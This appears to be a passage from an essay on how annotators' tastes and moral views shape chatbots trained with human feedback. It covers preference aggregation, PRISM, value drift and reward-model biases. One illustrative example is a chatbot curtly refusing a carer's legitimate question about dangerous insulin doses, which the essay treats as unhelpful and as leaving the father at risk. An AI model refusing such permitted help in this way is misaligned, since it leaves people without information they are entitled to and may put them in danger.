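Later in each experiment, students learned that someone else disagreed with them about a few statements they had firm views on. Goodwin and Darley scored each statement from 1 (least objective) to 3 (most objective), based on the earlier answers and whether students thought the other person must be mistaken. Ethical statements averaged 2.56 and 2.60 in the two experiments, close to facts at 2.91 and 2.70. Conventions averaged 2.00 and 1.97, and tastes 1.34 and 1.43.

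Students' answers about ethics varied more than these averages suggest. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment treated all eight ethical statements alike. Across all the statements in the opening task, students called conventions true more often than ethical claims (55% against 37%), largely because of two traffic rules. The higher score for ethics therefore depends partly on which statements the researchers used when telling students about the disagreement.

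*Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports two studies in which people treated ethical statements as significantly more objective than tastes. But Beebe describes a later experiment by Goodwin and Darley in which people considered an ethical statement more objective if they thought most others agreed with it. *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* reports that people's answers also depend on whether those who disagree are similar to each other.

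Because of this variation, asking whether there is a correct answer is an unreliable way to identify moral judgements. By that test, most of these students' views on abortion would count as taste. It is better to drop the requirement of a correct answer, since someone can think that reasonable people differ about abortion and still oppose it for reasons unrelated to what she enjoys. The students also agreed strongly with some statements of taste without treating them as objective, so they weren't just calling their strongest likings true. The experiments give good evidence that people distinguish taste from ethics in typical cases, but they don't provide a test that classifies every answer as one or the other.

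### Three replies and three changes

A developer could instead change part of a reply and see whether the annotator's verdict changes. This could be tried on the frozen-account story and two other replies. In the first, a woman who looks after her diabetic father asks how much insulin would be dangerous for him, and the chatbot answers "I can't help with that." In the second, a man asks whether a flu jab can give him flu, and the chatbot correctly says no, then adds that most people learn this at school.

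| Reply that an annotator rejects | After a change of tone | After a change of user | After a change of local custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal about insulin | An objection to curtness goes; an objection to leaving the father at risk stays | If the user is only curious, the objection about risk weakens, but the reply is just as unhelpful | Where brisk answers are normal, only the objection to curtness weakens |
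| Condescending answer about flu | The objection goes | It may go if the user asked for a mock-strict teacher | It may go where people don't hear the remark as an insult |
| Cheerful help with deceiving a friend | The objection stays | It stays for another debtor, but goes if the "deception" hides a surprise party | It probably stays, though it may weaken where friends expect excuses about money |

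*Likely results, which a developer would have to check with real annotators.*

The refusal example shows why one change isn't enough. If people still object to the refusal when its tone is gentler, their objection might be moral, or they might only find the answer useless. Changing the example so that the user is merely curious helps to tell these apart, because the refusal still doesn't give him what he wants but no longer puts anyone in danger.

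The tone test gives a misleading result for the condescending answer. An annotator may object to its tone because they believe it is wrong to belittle people. Removing the remark about school removes this moral objection too, which makes it look like taste. It would be more informative to check whether annotators who found the remark funny still rejected the reply.

An objection that varies with custom may still be moral rather than merely conventional. In a study by Shweder and colleagues, Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar considered it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indian participants believed fish would arouse the widow sexually and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit, causing great suffering. On this account, both groups thought it wrong to cause harm but disagreed about what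 causes it. People in two countries might likewise agree that a chatbot shouldn't humiliate anyone but disagree about which remarks are humiliating.

The reply that helps with deception is the clearest moral case, because only a change in what the deception does to the friend would remove the objection. But tone still matters, since an annotator who usually likes cheerful replies may be offended by a cheerful tone here because it presents cheating a friend as fun. A weighted sum of taste and morality, like the one in the vaping example, can't represent this reaction because it gives cheerfulness the same value whatever the reply helps someone do.

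### What a click leaves out

All of these tests need an annotator who can answer more questions. With only the clicks, a developer has to rely on assumptions about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a common assumption called Boltzmann rationality. For two responses, it multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model by β, which measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Reversing the signs of β and all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The clicks therefore fit two kinds of annotators equally well: those who tend to pick the reply they value more, and those who have the opposite values and tend to pick the reply they value less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such absurd alternatives. We reject them because of what we already know about people, and a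 developer needs the same kind of outside knowledge to tell a moral objection from a dislike.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead modelling a decision in three stages. An annotator comparing the two replies about the £400 first evaluates them separately for friendliness, usefulness and honesty. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, if she can, and finally decides. An ordinary preference dataset stores only the decision, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept may not reveal much about the evaluations behind it.

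A defender of reward models can reply that developers can give a model these evaluations as separate features, as they do when they collect separate labels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but have two objections. One is that concepts such as helpfulness are too complex to treat as observable features. This objection is stronger against simple checklists than against language models, which they say may approximate the meaning of many such concepts.

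The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a single score assumes people can always weigh one value against another. Sometimes they can't say that either option is better or that the two are equally good. Suppose an annotator has to choose between a comforting lie and a painful truth, and picks each half the time. A reward model will learn to score them equally. But if she thought they were equally good, slightly improving the layout of one reply should make her choose it more often. If she still picks each half the time, although the same improvement sways her in other comparisons, she probably hasn't found a way to weigh kindness against honesty.

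Developers don't have to reduce everything to one score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes keep one value within limits while maximising another, which resembles the cap on harm in Safe RLHF. They also suggest using language models' knowledge of evaluative words within more structured models of how people decide. This could supply some of the information missing from annotators' choices, but the meanings of "rude" and "honest" would then come from the people who wrote the language model's training text, who may not share the annotators' standards.

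## Whose morality ends up in the model

A language model may learn what counts as "rude" partly from the people who wrote its training text, as well as from annotators. Company employees write the annotators' instructions, choose whom to hire and decide how to combine the answers. Other people, or other models, wrote the example answers that the model imitated before anyone compared its responses. Any of them can affect what a chatbot treats as acceptable, and some may have more influence than the annotators.

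### Who the annotators were

Developers have published only scattered details about the people they hired. OpenAI surveyed the people who compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, and Google surveyed its chatbot's annotators for *LaMDA* (2022). *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reports some answers from OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's annotators.

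| Project | Number of people | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | 21 answered the survey | Several nationalities and ethnicities, but more likely to be white and American |
| InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 | Mostly English speakers in the US or Southeast Asia; 52.6% Southeast Asian and 31.6% white in the survey |
| LaMDA | 116 safety annotators | Crowdworkers, with people aged 25 to 34 over-represented |
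| HH-RLHF, the regular team of Bai and colleagues | About 30 | Upwork freelancers and American workers on Mechanical Turk |
| Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | 324 | All in the US; about 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks |

The InstructGPT percentages match counts of 10 and 6 people out of 19, so they are less precise than they look. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one person each, so nobody else checked that person's view of a borderline answer.

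None of these surveys seems to have asked about politics or moral beliefs. This is a serious omission, because people's beliefs about racism predicted their ratings of racist posts much better than their race did. The figures are also several years old, and comparable ones are hard to find for the people who judge responses for today's commercial chatbots. Academic researchers don't disclose much more. Saakyan and colleagues found only eight datasets they could use among 1,062 records, although many of the others may have been irrelevant.

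### PRISM's 1,500 participants

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to learn what a much broader group would choose. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults, born in 75 countries, through the research site Prolific. The UK and US samples, of 300 people each, roughly matched the national census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 smaller national studies. The sample still contained too many white, Western and educated people to represent the world.

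Participants first answered questions about their background and described in their own words how an AI should behave and what they valued in life. They also rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot. Most people wanted factual, fluent and helpful responses, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about whether a chatbot should reflect their values, with ratings that averaged 54 and were spread across the whole scale.

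Each person then had six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something people in their community would argue over. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, in case people started aiming for particular numbers. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good response, and told the models to keep to 50 words so that long answers wouldn't have an unfair advantage.

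People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, and Americans brought up abortion more than people from any other region. But people from very different backgrounds also asked the same questions. In one group of nearly identical prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People preferred different answers even when they asked the same question, so their choice of subject doesn't fully explain their disagreements.

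The ranking of the models varied with the participants and the subject of conversation. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower among people in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher among people in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. The regional shifts are weaker evidence of regional differences than they appear, because random samples of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings. In a small regional group, a model in the middle of the ranking could move several places by chance.

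### When some people choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone else. They repeatedly drew a small group from the US sample and found the model that this group rated highest. They then measured how well that model would serve the whole sample, using its average rating and how often people picked it over the other models in the opening round.

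Groups of 10 people chose a bad model more often than groups of 100. A group of 100 men tended to choose a worse model for the US sample than a representative group of the same size. A group of 100 white people seemed to choose a better model than a representative group for the sample as a whole, but a worse one for everyone who wasn't white, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

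Even the most popular model in the US sample was often not people's first choice. When participants saw it alongside three others, they picked it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

These results are good evidence that recruitment affects who gets a chatbot they like. They are weaker evidence about morality, since someone who preferred another model may just have found it friendlier. The simulation also picks from finished models instead of training a new one on each group's choices. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM's data for experiments that involve training, but it aims to adapt models to individual users.

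### What happens to a strong objection

Once developers have chosen their annotators, they have to combine the answers, and a strong objection can get lost. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer response A, while 40% object to it on moral grounds and choose B. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a gap of

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

in A's favour. The gap would be the same if the 40% had merely disliked A's bullet points. Say, with invented figures, that A is worth 1 point more than B to each person in the majority and 10 points less to each objector. On average, A is then worse by 3.4 points, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, but training still favours it.

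The votes may partly reflect how strongly the objectors feel, because people with mild preferences don't always choose the same answer. If the majority picks A only 62% of the time and the objectors almost never do, A gets about 38% of the votes and loses. But this effect soon reaches its limit, because someone who already picks B every time can't pick it more often, even if their objection is ten times as strong.

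Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. It might be who the annotator is, or which instructions they followed. The researchers prove that if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, a Bradley-Terry model will rank the responses by Borda count, an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating each of the others:

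$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ chosen over } b)$$

where *n* is the number of responses. With two responses, this amounts to a majority vote. With three, it can overturn one. Suppose the same annotators also judge response C, which everyone considers worse than B. The majority prefers A to B and B to C. The objectors prefer B to C and put A last.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
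|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

*How often each response wins (invented figures).*

B now gets the highest score, about 0.3 points above A, although 60% of annotators still prefer A to B. Adding C let the objectors show that A was their last choice, not just their second. How much a moral objection counts can therefore depend on which other responses happened to be in the dataset.

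Voters can also gain by exaggerating under Borda count. Suppose the objectors actually think C is worse than A. If they vote honestly, A beats C every time, A's Borda count rises to 80%, and A wins. If they pretend to prefer C, the figures match the table and B wins. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but campaigners who vote on a public website might.

Real datasets rarely compare every pair of responses, and a reward model estimates each response's score from its text instead of fitting each score separately. So the theorem is only an approximate guide to how training combines people's views.

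Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students in the US. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot give less information about the grant. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

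A better formula won't solve this in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which response has the higher average value, however many comparisons it has. Developers could ask people how strongly they feel, as PRISM's slider does, but one person's 90 may be another's 60. Stronger feelings also may not deserve more weight. Someone who considers any mention of contraception an outrage would count for more than people with milder and perhaps more sensible views. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues suggest instead giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

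A reward model can at least learn where the data conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to estimate a range of possible scores for each response, then ranked responses by a score near the bottom of the range. They trained it on both parts of HH-RLHF without labels showing whether a worker had judged helpfulness or harm. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% when they used the low score. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

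This caution works a bit like a veto, because a response scores badly if even a minority strongly rejects it. That seems right when the response explains how to make a weapon, but it might also let a minority that strongly dislikes numbered lists veto a response for using them.

### Values learned before the first comparison

What the model has already learned can also limit the effect of annotators' choices. In theory, RLHF only scales the starting model's probabilities up or down, so rare behaviour can stay rare even when annotators prefer it. Suppose the starting model refuses a certain request 1% of the time, and annotators' choices give refusing two more points of reward than complying. If each point multiplies the odds of refusing by *e*, the odds rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, and the model still refuses only about 7% of the time.

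Early research on whose views a model expresses relied on opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with those of Americans and found that some models trained on human feedback leaned left. Those models are now out of date, and Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Drifts* that tests of finished models reveal little about when or why a model came to express certain values.

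Bhatia and colleagues tested small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models repeatedly during training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics from PRISM, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

The largest and fastest changes came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on preference comparisons. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became 38 points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration. Nearly all of that change happened in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, instead became 15 points more likely to support immigration.

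Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat made models neutral because the GPT-3.5 responses in it tended to be neutral answers and refusals. A developer who uses WildChat to teach a model to follow instructions may therefore also copy OpenAI's choices about which questions to avoid, without asking any annotators about those choices.

Later training on comparisons from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF usually had less effect, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it causes "minimal to no" change in values. Their figures suggest this is a little too strong. No training method changed the share of any type of answer on abortion by more than 13 points, but one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

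The researchers attribute the generally small effect to the pairs in both datasets, where the chosen and rejected responses mostly take similar positions and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they generated new pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one response on each side of the issue. When the supportive response was always marked as preferred, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 53 points. The kind of reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT left support unchanged, probably because it penalises straying from the starting model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. Annotators' moral views can therefore change a model considerably, but only if they compare responses that differ morally and the training method lets the model adopt the positions they prefer.

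A reward model reflects the leanings of the language model it is built from, as well as annotators' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the models score possible one-word answers. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achieving individual goals, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships. When one developer trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, the Gemma version scored "Love" highest and the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest.

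The models also scored moral words differently. When the question was about something good, Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about care, loyalty and purity. The pattern was less consistent when the question was about the worst thing ever.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference between "freedom" and "love" in the original language models, before any reward training. They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same set of comparisons. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many.

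Two developers could buy the same labels and end up with models that have different values. The original language model influences the result twice, because it provides both the reward model's starting point and the probabilities that training adjusts. But a high score for the word "freedom" isn't a moral judgement, and nobody has shown that these reward models would disagree about whether a parent should read a child's messages.

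Annotators might also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the task. An informal experiment, posted on an online forum, tested this by training separate copies of a very small model on the choices of PRISM participants from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 comparisons from one country, all taken from the unguided conversations. The copies differed slightly in style, with the American one using more colons and the British one more question marks. But on international survey questions, no copy agreed reliably more with the country whose participants had supplied its training data. With so little data, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so it is only weak evidence that annotators don't pass on their opinions through unrelated choices.

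### Written rules and public input

In 2026, leading developers write down much of the morality they want their models to have. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. When Anthropic released a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training examples and rank possible responses. People still compare responses, but their choices are no longer the only way moral rules reach a model, and may not be the main one.

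A published constitution, like a rubric, can be criticized, but someone or something has to apply it. Developers increasingly give that job to language models, which weigh competing principles differently from human annotators. Saakyan and colleagues also found that language models couldn't reliably predict the safety ratings of people from particular cultures, even after training on such ratings. The trained models were more useful for finding items that people from different cultures would disagree about. An AI grader is therefore a poor substitute for the people it is supposed to represent, but it could help developers decide which questions to ask them.

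Both companies have asked members of the public about their rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version emphasised objectivity and impartiality more. The model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

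When people vote on principles instead of pairs of responses, their taste in layout has little influence. But a principle usually has to be quite general to win wide support. Two people can vote for impartiality and still disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion is impartial. Anthropic also decided how to merge and reword the proposals, and a language model then applied the resulting principles. The company later adopted a principle about disability rights from the exercise for Claude 3.

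For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to judge specific responses to contested questions, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and decided against others. Specific responses show how people would apply a principle, but people's judgements of them also reflect taste. In both projects, the company made the final decisions, so the participants' role was mainly advisory.

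### Developers, experts or the public

The disagreement over who should decide corresponds roughly to the roles that Coyne calls extension, evidence and authority. Developers can argue that they should decide because they have to answer for the result. If a chatbot helps a man hide his wife's medication, her family can complain to the company but cannot find the contractor whose choice made that answer more likely. A company can also apply one set of rules consistently and correct a bad rule quickly.

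A company's employees are a small group with commercial interests, and so are its customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a business using their model might want people to spend as much time as possible on its website, which those people may not want for themselves. They also say they aren't claiming that OpenAI's researchers, annotators or customers are the right source of preferences.

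When a moral question depends mainly on facts, experts have a good claim to decide it, because people sometimes want things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted chatbots to seem human, despite evidence that this can do harm. A psychologist might reasonably overrule those participants. When the facts are settled and people still disagree, it is much less clear who the experts are. Professional ethicists may argue better than most people, but that doesn't entitle them to decide for everyone else. Relevant knowledge may also come from experience. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people have specialised knowledge of their own communities' needs, which a panel of professors could lack.

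When expertise can't settle a dispute, it seems fairest to ask the people affected by the result. But someone must first decide who those people are. A sample that matches the US census represents Americans, while the chatbot may also have users in Nigeria and Indonesia. A majority can also outvote the same minority every time. Kirk and colleagues point out that people who discuss a question together may answer it differently from people who respond individually. They also describe participation in this kind of research as "thin", because the people whose feedback makes RLHF work usually get no share of the profits.

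Developers could avoid some of these disputes by giving different groups different models, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest. They concede that such models might still affect other people. If parents in one community choose a chatbot that helps them read their children's private messages, that choice also affects the children.

The vaping example involves decisions of all three kinds. Researchers who study families can find out whether secret searches tend to backfire. The company has to decide whether to let its chatbot answer, and take the blame if the answer causes trouble. A representative panel could consider whether parents are entitled to search at all. But PRISM accepted only adults, so a panel recruited the same way would include many parents but no fifteen-year-olds.
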